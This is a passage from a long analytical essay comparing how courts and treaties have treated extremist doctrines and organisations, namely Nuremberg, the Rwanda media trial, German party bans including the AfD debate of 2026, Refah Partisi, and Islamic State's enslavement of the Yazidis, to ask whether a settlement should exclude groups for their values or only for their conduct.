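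Hans Fritzsche was a popular radio commentator who ran the propaganda ministry's radio division from 1942. He told listeners that Jews had caused the war and that their fate had turned out "as unpleasant as the Führer predicted". The judges acquitted him, finding that his speeches did not urge persecution or extermination and that no evidence showed he knew of the killings. He had also tried twice to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed. The judges thought he had wanted to rouse support for Hitler and the war, and that he was too junior to have devised the propaganda campaigns.

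The Soviet judge dissented, calling Fritzsche's responsibility "fully proven", in a passage PHDN also reproduces. A German denazification court was also harsher than the tribunal, sentencing him to nine years of hard labour in January 1947, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hans Fritzsche*.

Both men expressed antisemitic views in public, so belief cannot explain the different verdicts. The judges distinguished them by what they had called for and what they had known. This distinction is workable, but a careful propagandist can exploit it by telling an audience for years that a minority is to blame for everything and leaving someone else to suggest what to do about it.

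### Abolishing the party

Almost a year before the judgment, the Allies had outlawed the Nazi Party itself. On 10 October 1945 the Control Council, through which the four powers jointly governed Germany, enacted Law No. 2, the text of which appears in the US Department of State's *An October, 1945 statute outlaws the Nazi Party in Germany* (1945). The law abolished the party and its affiliates, confiscated their property, and forbade anyone to re-form them "whether under the same or different name". Its appendix lists dozens of bodies, including leagues of doctors and teachers.

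This was a political decision, and nobody had to prove what a given league had done or whether its members had known of any crime. The Allies did cite conduct. The stated purpose of an earlier order dissolving the party, reprinted as Military Government's *Law No. 5* (1947), was to end a "regime of lawlessness, terror, and inhumanity". But they also objected to the doctrine. A September 1945 proclamation by the Control Council (1945) provided for "the suppression of Nazi ideology and teaching".

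Law No. 2 excluded a movement without excluding all its members. It stripped the organisations of everything they had, but a former member who had committed no crime lost only the organisation under this law. Other measures went further, such as a 1946 Control Council directive that provided for the internment and surveillance of "potentially dangerous Germans". A settlement could follow Law No. 2 by taking a share away from a movement that had committed forbidden acts, while letting its former members claim shares as part of some other group.

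The ban on re-forming is hard to apply. If a new party has a new name and mostly new members, officials can recognise it as the old one only by its ideas, leaders or methods. German courts faced this problem when they banned a successor party after the war. For the next generation of adherents, a sanction for past conduct becomes a rule about what they believe.

### Incitement in Rwanda

The Nuremberg judges recognised conspiracy as a separate crime only for aggressive war. They disregarded the charge that the defendants had conspired to commit crimes against humanity, because the charter did not create such an offence. The Genocide Convention of 1948 filled part of that gap. Its Article III makes conspiracy, direct and public incitement, attempt and complicity punishable, as well as genocide itself. A court can punish conspiracy, incitement and attempt even if the genocide never happens,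 whereas complicity requires that somebody commits it.

The UN created the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) to try crimes committed in 1994. Its statute contains the same list, as the ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* records. The three defendants had used the media or party politics against the Tutsi minority. Nahimana, a historian, and Barayagwiza, a lawyer, helped found the radio station RTLM, and Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, incitement and other crimes.

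The appeals judges reversed many of those findings in November 2007 and defined incitement more clearly. According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the offence is complete as soon as someone utters, broadcasts or publishes the words. It excludes hate speech that does not directly incite genocide. A call to kill need not be explicit, however, because judges may consider how the audience would have understood an ambiguous phrase at the time.

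The judges then applied this to RTLM. The genocide began after Rwanda's president died on 6 April 1994. The judges concluded that none of the broadcasts they examined from January up to that date directly incited genocide, but they upheld the finding that some later broadcasts did. Streicher had likewise been convicted for what he published while people were being murdered.

The newspaper *Kangura* is better evidence that the offence can apply early. The judges found that some of its 1994 articles directly incited genocide, although nobody had proved that the paper contributed significantly to the killings. In principle, a prosecutor could have brought that charge without waiting for a massacre. It is less clear how confident a court would have been at that stage, because the ICTR judges allowed the genocide itself to count as one sign of how people had understood the words, and an earlier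 court would not have had that evidence.

The judges also separated speech from other conduct. They upheld Barayagwiza's genocide conviction because he had told militiamen at roadblocks to stop and kill Tutsi. They overturned Nahimana's because no evidence showed that he had played an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April. Nahimana remained guilty of incitement because he had authority over the station's staff and failed to stop or punish them. The news report *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007) records that the judges cut his life sentence to 30 years. In *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007), Rwanda's representative to the tribunal called the ruling the most controversial appeal judgment he had heard there.

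### A treaty against racist ideas

Article 4 of the convention against racial discrimination goes well beyond incitement to genocide. It requires states to punish the spreading of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, to outlaw organisations that promote and incite racial discrimination, and to make participation in them an offence. States must do this with due regard for rights such as free expression. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* lists 182 parties, so most governments have accepted at least some version of this duty.

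The United States ratified the convention in October 1994 with a reservation, a statement by which a state declines part of a treaty. In the text published by the United Nations, it refused any obligation, "in particular under Articles 4 and 7", to restrict speech, expression and association that its constitution protects. American courts generally allow advocacy to be punished only when the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, so a law against racist ideas as such would fail that test.

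*Freedom of Speech, Expression and Association*, an official explanation of the reservation, notes that in 1992 the country had made a similar one to Article 20 of the covenant on civil and political rights, which covers war propaganda and incitement. Other states have also qualified their acceptance of Article 4. Antigua and Barbuda interprets it as requiring new laws only where it considers them necessary, according to *Internationaal Verdrag inzake de uitbanning van alle vormen van rassendiscriminatie* in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

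No state may opt out of a peremptory norm, so the reservations to Article 4 suggest that the duty to suppress racist ideas is not peremptory, although the ban on racial discrimination is. A settlement that borrowed only peremptory norms would probably omit Article 4, and its drafters would have to argue for a ban on racist ideas on its merits.

The best argument for a wider prohibition is the record of RTLM. The appeals judges did not think the station had directly incited genocide in its months of broadcasting before April 1994, but a ban on spreading racial hatred could have applied to those broadcasts. Rwanda had been a party to the convention since 1975, however, and such a ban is of little use when the officials who must enforce it sympathise with the offenders. Barayagwiza, one of the station's founders, was a director in the country's foreign ministry.

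### Extension or replacement

Whether a preparatory offence extends a conduct rule or replaces it depends on what adherents remain free to do. A believer in racial supremacy can refrain from attempting genocide, plotting it or calling for it, and still teach and organise around the rest of his doctrine. Bans on these acts restrict him little more than the ban on genocide itself, because someone who means to obey that ban has no use for a plan to break it. A rule against knowingly belonging to an organisation that is committing crimes restricts him more, but he can comply by leaving.

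Under Article 4 he would have to stop spreading the doctrine and disband his organisation, even if everyone in it had sincerely renounced violence. He could keep his opinions only as private thoughts. People who may not organise around a value system or pass it on could hardly use a share of the future in the way a settlement is meant to allow. So for racist doctrines, Article 4 would work as a value rule, although its drafters wrote it as a list of acts. Many people would think this result is right, but they should defend it as a judgment on the doctrine, because calling it a rule about conduct hides that judgment.

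A ban on incitement misses someone who has a murderous goal but says nothing incriminating until he is strong enough to act. A ban on conspiracy fits him better, and would have fitted Hitler's meeting in November 1937. But Hitler held that meeting in secret, and prosecutors proved what he had said there only after the war. A wider ban on speech would not have exposed it either. Parties to a settlement who feared such a group would gain more from a right to inspect what it was building than from adding another offence.

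## German party bans: acting before the forbidden act is possible

Someone who wants to commit a forbidden act but is too weak to do it has good reason to obey the law for now. He can found a party, contest elections and recruit without breaking a conduct rule. The people who drafted West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had seen this happen, so they allowed a court to dissolve a party before it could carry out its plans. Judges have since had to decide what counts as proof of a party's aims, and whether to dissolve a party that has no hope of achieving them.

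### Loewenstein and Article 21

Militant democracy is the idea that a democracy may restrict parties that aim to abolish it. The term comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. In two articles in 1937, he argued that fascism was a technique for winning power more than a body of ideas, and that it worked because democracies gave their freedoms to people who meant to destroy democracy. He wanted democracies to fight back by law, even if that meant restricting fundamental rights to some extent. Many of the measures he discussed were ordinary conduct rules, such as bans on private militias and political uniforms, but he also favoured outlawing subversive movements altogether.

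Article 21(2) of the Basic Law follows the second approach. A party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. The federal government, the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) may each apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains. Until it does, officials may not act against the party's existence, however hostile it is. If the court finds the conditions met, it must dissolve the party.

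The Federal Constitutional Court has narrowed the "free democratic basic order" to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, according to its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017). This makes it harder for a government to stretch the phrase to cover any opponent. A party may campaign for a constitutional monarchy, a centralised state or government by referendum, but it may not aim at a one-party state or at an inferior legal status for some races. The list of forbidden aims is therefore about as short as the list of peremptory norms, though it still prohibits aims rather than acts.

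### Two bans in the 1950s

The court has banned only two parties. In 1952 it dissolved a successor to the Nazi Party, the Socialist Reich Party, which had won 11 per cent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony the year before. In 1956 it dissolved the Communist Party of Germany, which had won 2.2 per cent at the 1953 federal election and lost all its seats in the Bundestag.

In both cases the judges looked for the party's real aims, whatever it said in public. They accepted evidence from leaders' speeches, training materials and party newspapers as well as the official programme. If they had considered only the programme, any party could have protected itself by publishing a harmless one.

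The judges in the Communist case also held that they could ban a party even if it had no chance of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. They could do so only if the party worked systematically towards those aims, but political parties exist to pursue their aims, so this condition protected few of them. For anyone who wanted to organise around the doctrine, the 1956 standard came close to a rule against values rather than acts.

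### The NPD: forbidden aims and no prospects

The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), founded in 1964, wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community". Its programme demanded laws to send foreigners home and would have allowed only Germans to buy German land. The Bundesrat applied for a ban in 2013. In January 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the party, even though the judges unanimously found that its aims violated human dignity and democracy, that it resembled the Nazi Party, and that it was working systematically to abolish the constitutional order.

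The judges based their reasoning on the word "seek" in Article 21. They wrote that a party ban is not "a prohibition of views or ideology", so a party can be banned only if it goes beyond professing its aims and actually fights the constitutional order. Its methods need not be criminal, but there must be "specific and weighty indications" that its success is at least possible, a condition the judges called potentiality. They expressly abandoned the 1956 standard by adding this condition.

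The court judges potentiality by factors such as membership, money, election results and allies. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the federal parliament or any state parliament, and no other party in those parliaments would work with it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) describes the party's success by democratic means as "entirely impossible". Violence would have changed the assessment, because the judges treat a party's use of force as in itself strong evidence of potentiality. So would an "atmosphere of fear" that kept people out of politics, even in one region. The judges found that the party had dominated its surroundings only in Jamel, a tiny village they treated as a special case.

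Theil (2017), in *A vote of confidence for the German democratic order*, notes that some commentators disliked the new category this created for parties that are neither constitutional nor unconstitutional. Norbert Lammert, the president of the Bundestag, told DW that a liberal constitution should allow bans only where there is "a truly serious danger" of a party achieving its aims. But Thomas Kreuzer, a Bavarian conservative, called it a fallacy to let radicals work until their goals were within reach, the Morning Star reported. Ronald Lauder, the president of the World Jewish Congress, pointed out that Hitler's party had not needed long to achieve its aims, according to Jewish News' *Far-right party no threat to German democracy, high court rules*.

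Lauder's point is serious, because the Nazi Party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and was the largest party in parliament four years later. The judges had this history in mind when they set the threshold at possible success. They thought waiting until success was probable would defeat the article's purpose. But the judgment on the NPD came more than three years after the application, and a party that grew as fast as Hitler's could be in government before the judges ruled.

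The Nazi Party of 1928 would probably have been banned under the 2017 test, because the judges would have counted its street fighters' violence against it. The test is weakest against a party that keeps its members peaceful, stays small for decades and then grows quickly.

Watching such a party closely can taint the evidence against it. The first attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the state had informants among the party's leaders, so nobody could be sure whether the statements in evidence came from the party or the state. The court now requires the authorities to withdraw informants from the leadership during proceedings, and they may not rest their case on material that informants played a crucial part in writing. If the sides in a settlement inspect one another, they will need a similar rule, or inspectors could help to produce the plots they report.

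### Cutting off the money

The judges in the 2017 case hinted that the federal parliament could amend the constitution to allow milder sanctions, according to a research note by Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), a state parliament. The federal parliament did so in July 2017. Under the new Article 21(3), the court can exclude a party from state funding for six years if it is "oriented towards" abolishing the free democratic basic order.

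In January 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court excluded the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("the homeland"), from state funding. It was the first ruling of its kind, according to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*. In practice the party lost little, since it had won 0.1 per cent of the vote in 2021 and no longer qualified for the money. The legal change was larger because, as the court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) explains, potentiality is irrelevant to this sanction, so the judges can impose it on a party with no chance of success.

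The judges still required more than bad opinions, and they found it in the party's organisation, election campaigns, public festivals, information stands and links with other extremists. Almost every working party does all of these things except the last. Ordinary political activity is therefore enough for an organised group with the forbidden aims to lose its funding.

This is probably the best German precedent for a value rule. The judges reasoned that a party is entitled to equal treatment only as far as it respects democratic principles. The penalty left the party legal and its members free to vote and campaign. A share of the future resembles a subsidy in some ways, since it too gives people resources to pursue what they believe in. But the German sanction lasts six years, after which those who sought it must prove their case again, while the loss of a share in a permanent settlement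 would never expire.

### The AfD in December 2026

The case of the AfD (Alternative for Germany), a party that is at least partly far-right, is almost the reverse of the NPD's. The AfD is clearly strong enough to win power, but people disagree about its aims and about whether a ban would be wise. It won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026 (Nichau 2026, *unerwartet*). On 2 December, Tageblatt reported that Ulrich Siegmund could soon become the first AfD politician to lead a state government. Nobody had yet applied to the court for a ban.

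Pressure to apply for a ban has grown since the summer. In August at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter demanding proceedings without delay, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Later that month the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, backed proceedings, according to dpa-AFX's *Özdemir und Pistorius* (2026).

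An application to ban the AfD is most likely to come through the Bundesrat. In October the sociologist Gerald Knaus said it was three votes short there, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl, wants the chamber to apply (*Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026)). Its new president, the conservative state premier Hendrik Wüst, wants the case at least examined, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ein AfD-Ministerpräsident rückt näher* (2026). Alice Weidel, the AfD's leader, expects an application in 2027, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

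Supporters of a ban argue that the party's policies violate human dignity and democracy, and that the state must act, in the lawyers' words, "before it is too late". A legal opinion published in June by the GFF, a civil liberties group, also concluded that the party is unconstitutional. Supporters often cite a meeting in Potsdam in November 2023, where AfD politicians and right-wing extremists discussed pressing German citizens from immigrant families to leave the country, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. If that is the party's policy, it is hard to reconcile with the equal citizenship that the judges defended in the NPD case. But applicants would have to show that it is the party's policy, and the court attributes the statements of ordinary members to a party only if the party approved or condoned them.

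Much of the case against a ban is that it would take away the first choice of millions of voters. The 2017 judgment itself describes open debate as the Basic Law's most effective weapon against totalitarian ideologies. An application for a ban could also fail, which would let the party advertise itself as officially constitutional. In a May 2026 poll that Correctiv reproduces, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

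The BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat seen as model* (2024) reported that some people saw the 2024 funding judgment as a model for dealing with the AfD. Cutting off the party's state funding would be a milder penalty than a ban, but not much easier to win, because potentiality, which the applicants would no longer have to prove, is the easiest part of the case against the AfD.

Under the potentiality test, the court will refuse to ban a party while it is small, and by the time the party is strong enough to be banned lawfully, so many people may support it that a ban seriously damages democracy. The period in which a ban is lawful and does little damage may therefore be very short, or may not exist. This is not a reason to return to the standard of 1956, under which the state could dissolve parties that threatened nobody.

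### Refah Partisi and the European test

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled on the dissolution of a party that had already been in government. Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party founded in Turkey in 1983, became the largest party in parliament in 1995 and led a coalition for about a year. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 as a centre of activities against secularism. In February 2003 the Strasbourg court's 17-judge Grand Chamber unanimously upheld the dissolution.

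The Grand Chamber asked in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* whether the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' and members' words and acts could be attributed to the whole party, and whether those words and acts gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy (Moe 2003). The court held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its policy. It considered the risk imminent because Refah had 158 of 450 seats, was gaining support and had a real chance of governing alone.

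The German and European tests differ in detail, but under both, forbidden aims can justify banning a party only if it has a real capacity to achieve them. The party need not have broken any law.

The main criticism of the Refah judgment concerns the evidence of the party's aims. The case rested on scattered statements and gestures by party figures over about six years. Some were alarming, including a member of parliament's promise to fight to the end for sharia, or Islamic law, and hints that the party might use force. But the party's programme accepted secularism. Three of the seven judges dissented in an earlier round of the case (Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza 2001, in *Case of Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*). They observed that nobody had prosecuted the party's three leading members for the statements in question. They also contrasted Refah with the German Communists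 of the 1950s, who had openly said they wanted a dictatorship of the proletariat.

The Turkish government replied that Islamic politicians characteristically conceal their intentions. This may be true of some of them, as of other politicians, but it is a dangerous argument for a court to accept. If moderation is a sign of concealment, a party cannot prove its innocence. An adherent who is waiting for power and a sincere convert to peaceful politics behave the same way until one of them has power.

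Moe notes that Refah carried out no radical Islamist programme while in power and left office peacefully. The Strasbourg judges gave this little weight because the party had governed only in coalition. Moe mainly objects that the judges relied on stereotypes of Muslims. By describing sharia as "stable and invariable", he argues, they treated the views of a fundamentalist minority as the religion itself. He thinks they could have built a slender case for the ban on the threats of violence alone, without ruling on Islamic doctrine, which would have made for a better judgment. The legal scholar Brett Scharffs, by contrast, no longer thinks the decision was an overreaction, according to the International Center for Law and Religion Studies' *Brett G. Scharffs on the Evolution of His Thinking About Refah Partisi*.

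Refah's leader had proposed a plurality of legal systems, in which each religious community would live under its own private law. The judges held that this would discriminate between people by religion and stop the state from guaranteeing everyone's rights. A settlement that gave each value system its own territory and laws would go much further than Refah's proposal. To meet the judges' objection, it would need common rules that protect individuals against their own community, and someone outside the community to enforce them.

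### When nobody can reopen the case

The 2017 judges could leave the NPD legal without much risk because their decision was not final. If the party had started to grow, the Bundesrat could have applied again for a ban. In the meantime, its opponents could outvote it, and the police could arrest members who broke the law.

In a permanent settlement these safeguards may disappear. Suppose one per cent of the available resources goes to a group that believes in slavery but has never enslaved anyone. By German standards the group would be too small to ban. Inside its own territory, though, it would not need to win a majority or persuade coalition partners, and it may control the police, the food supply and every way out. Jamel was a special case in Germany because the NPD dominated nowhere else, whereas a settlement would give every group a place to dominate.

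In Germany, capacity separates dangerous parties from harmless ones, but a settlement gives every group the capacity to mistreat people on its own territory. If all groups have the same capacity, only their aims distinguish them, and a rule modeled on Article 21 becomes a value rule.

The drafters might accept that result because wrongly admitting a group would be irreversible, but so would wrongly excluding one. Suppose that 50 groups hold ugly doctrines, all behave well, and one is waiting for the chance to enslave people. If the drafters admit all 50, that group's victims may never be rescued. Excluding them all would permanently deny 49 harmless communities their share, and nobody would discover the mistake, because the excluded groups could never show how they would have behaved.

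A probation period would help only a little. Groups could receive their shares in stages and forfeit the rest if they committed a forbidden act. That would catch impatient groups and give some doctrines time to soften, as the Latter-day Saints' did. But a group that knows when probation ends can wait until then, especially if it expects to pursue its final goal for thousands of years.

The record of party bans also gives reason to fear whoever would decide on exclusions. Refah was the fifteenth party Turkey had dissolved in recent times. The Strasbourg court had already examined three of the earlier dissolutions and found a violation of freedom of association in each. In two of those cases, the authorities had begun proceedings within a fortnight of the party's formation, before it could do much. Kogacioglu, in *Progress, Unity, and Democracy*, compares Refah's case with that of a pro-Kurdish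 party that the same Turkish court dissolved for alleged separatism. Refah supposedly threatened secularism, and the pro-Kurdish party national unity. A state that can ban parties on such broad grounds can ban many lawful opponents.

Germany has stronger protections. A ban needs a two-thirds majority of the judges, the law forbids few aims, and a banned party can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But the politicians who apply for a ban still compete with the party for votes. In a settlement that divides the future, those seeking to exclude a group would have an even stronger motive, because each exclusion would leave more for everyone else. There might also be no outside court to hear the excluded group's complaint.

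Drafters could avoid much of this by limiting what any group can do on its own territory, whatever it believes. Every group would have to admit inspectors, and none could build defences strong enough to keep out rescuers. Groups would then differ in capacity again, and the enforcers could respond to a group that was breaking out of the limits without first settling what its doctrine meant. But no group would ever have complete control of its share. The enforcers would also need enough power to overcome any group, so the settlement would have to protect everyone against them as well.

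## Islamic State's enslavement of the Yazidis: who decides what a doctrine requires

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had cities, courts and an army with which to carry out what it preached, while the NPD never dominated more than a village. Islamic State killed and enslaved Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, and published a religious justification. Muslim scholars from many countries replied that their religion forbade these acts. Anyone applying a value rule to this case would have to decide whose account of the doctrine to accept.

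### The attack and the slave markets

In the early hours of 3 August 2014, Islamic State fighters attacked the Sinjar region, home to about 400,000 Yazidis. The Kurdish forces guarding it withdrew without ordering an evacuation. *They came to destroy* (2016), a UN Human Rights Council report by the Commission of Inquiry on Syria, reconstructs what followed using 45 interviews with survivors and others who had direct knowledge.

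The fighters divided their captives by age and sex. They killed men and older boys who refused to convert, including hundreds from the village of Kocho, and put the converts to forced labour. They took boys aged seven and over from their mothers, gave them Islamic names and trained them to fight. They sold women, and girls from the age of nine, as slaves. Tens of thousands of people had fled up Mount Sinjar, where the group trapped them without food or water in temperatures above 50°C.

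Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues (2017) interviewed 988 displaced Yazidi households from Sinjar. *Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population* estimates that about 3,100 Yazidis died and that Islamic State kidnapped about 6,800. The margins are wide (2,100 to 4,400 dead, and 4,200 to 10,800 kidnapped) because the households reported only 43 deaths and 83 kidnappings. The true figures may well be higher, since families with no survivors could not be interviewed. More than half of the dead died on Mount Sinjar, and nearly all of those were children.

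The trade in captives was organised. Officials registered the women and girls, offered 80 per cent of them to individual fighters and kept the rest as the group's collective property. A central committee ran the markets. Buyers at one market in Syria's Homs province had to register in advance and submit sealed bids. Prices ranged from $200 to $1,500, and a buyer could resell his captive, give her away or leave her to someone in his will. These are powers of ownership, so we can establish that the group practised slavery in the legal sense without studying its theology.

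The commission thought the ideology controlled most of the fighters, because they treated captives in nearly the same way across a wide area. But some members broke the group's ban on selling captives to outsiders, which was punishable by death, because families would pay between $10,000 and $40,000 to get a relative back.

In June 2016 the commission determined that Islamic State had committed genocide and was still committing it, with more than 3,200 women and children in captivity. It found that the group had committed all five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. The group's publications were unusually direct evidence of intent. Islamic State in theory allowed Christians to live under its rule if they paid a tax, but it would not let Yazidis live there as Yazidis.

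### A religious argument for slavery

Before the attack, Islamic State asked its students of religious law to determine whether Yazidis were Muslims who had abandoned the faith or had always been polytheists. Most jurists held that nobody could enslave apostate women, who instead had to repent or die. If Yazidis had always been polytheists, fighters could enslave them. The group decided that they had always been polytheists and explained its reasoning that October in *Dabiq*, its English-language magazine.

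In *Redeeming Slavery*, Kecia Ali (2016), a professor of religion at Boston University, compares this article and other Islamic State texts with the arguments of the group's opponents. *Dabiq*'s writers argued that Muslims had given up slavery when they gave up holy war and God's law, so bringing it back proved that the group was restoring both. They also claimed that slavery would reduce sexual sin by giving men a lawful alternative to marriage.

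The article's other argument, according to Brookings' *Satan's Slaves*, rested on a saying of Muhammad that the Last Day would be near when "the slave girl shall give birth to her master". The author reasoned that this could be a sign only in an age that had banned slavery, and so took the revival of slavery as the sign. Mirza (2017) argues that this reading is modern. The medieval scholars whom the article quotes thought the saying should be read broadly and not used in legal discussions or to expand slavery.

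The group also issued two manuals in Arabic for its followers. One is a pamphlet of 32 questions and answers that begins with basics such as what a captive is. Ali points out that premodern jurists would have taken such basics for granted, and infers that the readers knew almost nothing about the institution they were reviving. Yet she finds the manuals' rules broadly consistent with classical Islamic law, including the passages that encourage owners to free their slaves.

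Slavery was not clearly a duty for the group's members. The texts Ali describes treat it as permissible and meritorious, and she mentions no rule requiring fighters to buy slaves. Slavery was closer to a requirement for the group as a government, which wanted to restore the whole of religious law as it understood it and counted slavery as part of that law. The commission went further and wrote that the group considered its abuse of the Yazidis "mandated" by its religious interpretation.

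*Dabiq* also told readers that God would ask Muslims on Judgment Day about the Yazidis' "continual existence". This resembles a final goal because it concerns whether a people exists, rather than what any one believer does.

### The scholars' reply

In September 2014, shortly before the *Dabiq* article, 126 Muslim scholars and religious figures released an open letter to the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. They condemned 24 of the group's practices, according to the Wilson Center's *Muslims Against ISIS Part 3*. The letter's summary includes the line "The re-introduction of slavery is forbidden in Islam."

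The signatories gave two main reasons. Muslims had agreed for over a century that slavery was prohibited, and in Islamic law a consensus of scholars can settle a question. Muslim countries had also signed treaties against slavery, and the Quran commands believers to keep their agreements. The signatories also rejected the group's classification of the Yazidis, writing that Muslims must treat them as People of the Scripture, the category that includes Jews and Christians. If so, enslaving Yazidis was unjustified even under the group's own rules.

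Ali finds the letter's history much weaker than its conclusion. The signatories claimed that no scholar disputes that abolishing slavery is one of Islam's aims. Ali calls this claim "absurd and ahistorical". Early Muslims owned slaves, and jurists spent centuries regulating the practice. They encouraged owners to free slaves, but encouraging emancipation presupposes that people will go on owning slaves. She observes that both the signatories and their opponents projected their present positions back to the beginning of Islam.

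Her criticism does not weaken the letter as evidence of what Muslims believe now. Bernard Freamon, a law professor who has campaigned for a new scholarly consensus against slavery, thinks both Sunni and Shia doctrine allow such a consensus. Seton Hall Law's *Professor Freamon creates website directed at abolishing slavery in the Muslim World* explains that the difficulty is bringing together the scholars with the standing to declare it. Muslims have no equivalent of the Latter-day Saints' president, who could announce that a practice was over, and a faction that rejects the scholars' authority can go on claiming that the old rules apply.

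Muslim-majority states had ended legal slavery long before the letter. Saudi Arabia, whose courts apply Islamic law, abolished it in 1962 without changing its religion. Mauritania, an Islamic republic, abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make it a crime until 2007, and masters there kept slaves in the meantime. An official who judged Mauritania in 1981 by its declared position rather than its conduct would have approved of a country where people were still enslaved.

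Christianity has a similar history. Christians who now regard slavery as an atrocity read the same Bible that its defenders in the American South cited. *The West, the Muslim World, and Slavery* (2016) notes that these defenders, such as Richard Furman of South Carolina, cited both the Old and New Testaments.

### Whose reading would a value rule adopt?

Under a value rule, officials would have to say what a doctrine holds before they could exclude it. If they relied on scripture and classical law, they would find detailed rules for owning slaves, and could end up excluding Muslims who do not want to own slaves. If they went by what most adherents believe, they would avoid that mistake but admit Islamic State's supporters. They could treat each faction as a separate doctrine, but then someone would have to decide where each faction ends and who belongs to it.

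Scholars of religion are poorly placed to settle what Islam requires. Ali writes that her discipline studies how each group makes its claim to the tradition and does not judge which groups are Islamic. She also reports that commentators worry that treating Islamic State as a legitimate representative of Islam helps its cause. Officials who excluded Islam because of slavery would endorse *Dabiq*'s account of the religion over that of the scholars who condemned it. The European judges in the Refah case took a similar risk when they generalised about sharia.

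A more careful value rule would name a proposition rather than a religion. It might deny a share to anyone who believes it is right to enslave captured polytheists, whatever faith that person professes. This avoids any ruling on what Islam requires, and it's probably the best way to write such a rule. But the proposition covers very different people. A traditionalist may think that God once permitted slavery under conditions that will never return, while a recruiter for Islamic State thinks that those conditions hold today. Both might answer yes to a badly worded question, and the recruiter would lie if the question were worded well enough to tell them apart.

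A conduct rule distinguishes the traditionalist from the recruiter by what each does. A community that reads its scripture as permitting slavery but keeps no slaves gets a share, while one that reads the same passage and opens a slave market loses its share. Nobody has to decide which of them understood the passage correctly. However, the rule identifies the second community only after it has enslaved people. Islamic State had researched how to classify the Yazidis before it attacked them, but described this research in public only when thousands were already in captivity, so even people enforcing a value rule would have needed spies to learn of it in time.

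### Trials of individuals

Courts in Europe have tried people for what they did to particular captives. The first genocide verdict against a member of Islamic State came in Frankfurt on 30 November 2021, according to Reuters' *Germany jails Islamic State member for life over role in Yazidi genocide* (2021). The defendant, an Iraqi named Taha al-J., had bought a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter. ICCT's *Case: Taha al-J.* recounts that he forced the mother to stand barefoot in a stone courtyard in extreme heat and tied the girl outside a window in direct sunlight. The girl died of heatstroke. The judges sentenced him to life in prison and ordered him to pay €50,000 in compensation.

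The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court's *Genocide to the detriment of the Yazidi religious group* (2021) cites, among the provisions at its head, the form of genocide that consists of causing serious physical or mental harm to members of a group. A man with two captives can therefore commit genocide by seriously harming them, if he intends to destroy the group they belong to. To convict him, judges have to consider what he thought about Yazidis and what he was trying to achieve, but they need not consider whether his religion supports him, because his intent would be the same either way.

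A Munich court sentenced his wife, Jennifer W., to ten years in prison. A court spokesperson, quoted in GPIL's *German Court Sentences IS Wife to Ten Years' Imprisonment*, explained that she had only limited means of ending the captives' enslavement and realised very late that the girl might die. In 2023 the court raised her sentence to 14 years. The victims' lawyers, Clooney, von Wistinghausen and colleagues (2023), report in *German ISIS member sentenced to an extended prison term* that the judges now counted it against her that she had intentionally furthered the group's policy of destroying the Yazidi religion. Ideology therefore lengthened her sentence only because she had acted on it.

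Other defendants played smaller parts. In July 2022 a Hamburg court sentenced Jalda A., a German, to five and a half years for aiding and abetting genocide and for other crimes against one young Yazidi woman (Clooney, Mehner and colleagues, 2022, *German Court Hands Down Second Genocide Conviction Against ISIS Member*). In February 2025 a Stockholm court convicted a Swedish woman of genocide for keeping Yazidi women and children as slaves in Raqqa and sentenced her to 12 years.

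A trial that opened in Munich in May 2025 ended on 13 July 2026 with two more genocide convictions. The Munich Higher Regional Court's *Criminal proceedings against Twana H.S. and Asia R.A.* (2026) records a life sentence for the husband and a juvenile sentence of nine and a half years for the wife. Between 2015 and 2017 the couple had held two Yazidi girls, aged 5 and 12, whom they beat and scalded with boiling water. They handed the girls to other Islamic State members before leaving for Germany, where they applied for asylum. The wife's lawyers argued that she had been forced into the marriage and had no ties to Islamic State, but the judges disagreed, according to Syriac Press' *German Court Sentences Former ISIS Couple for Genocide and Crimes Against Yezidis* (2026).

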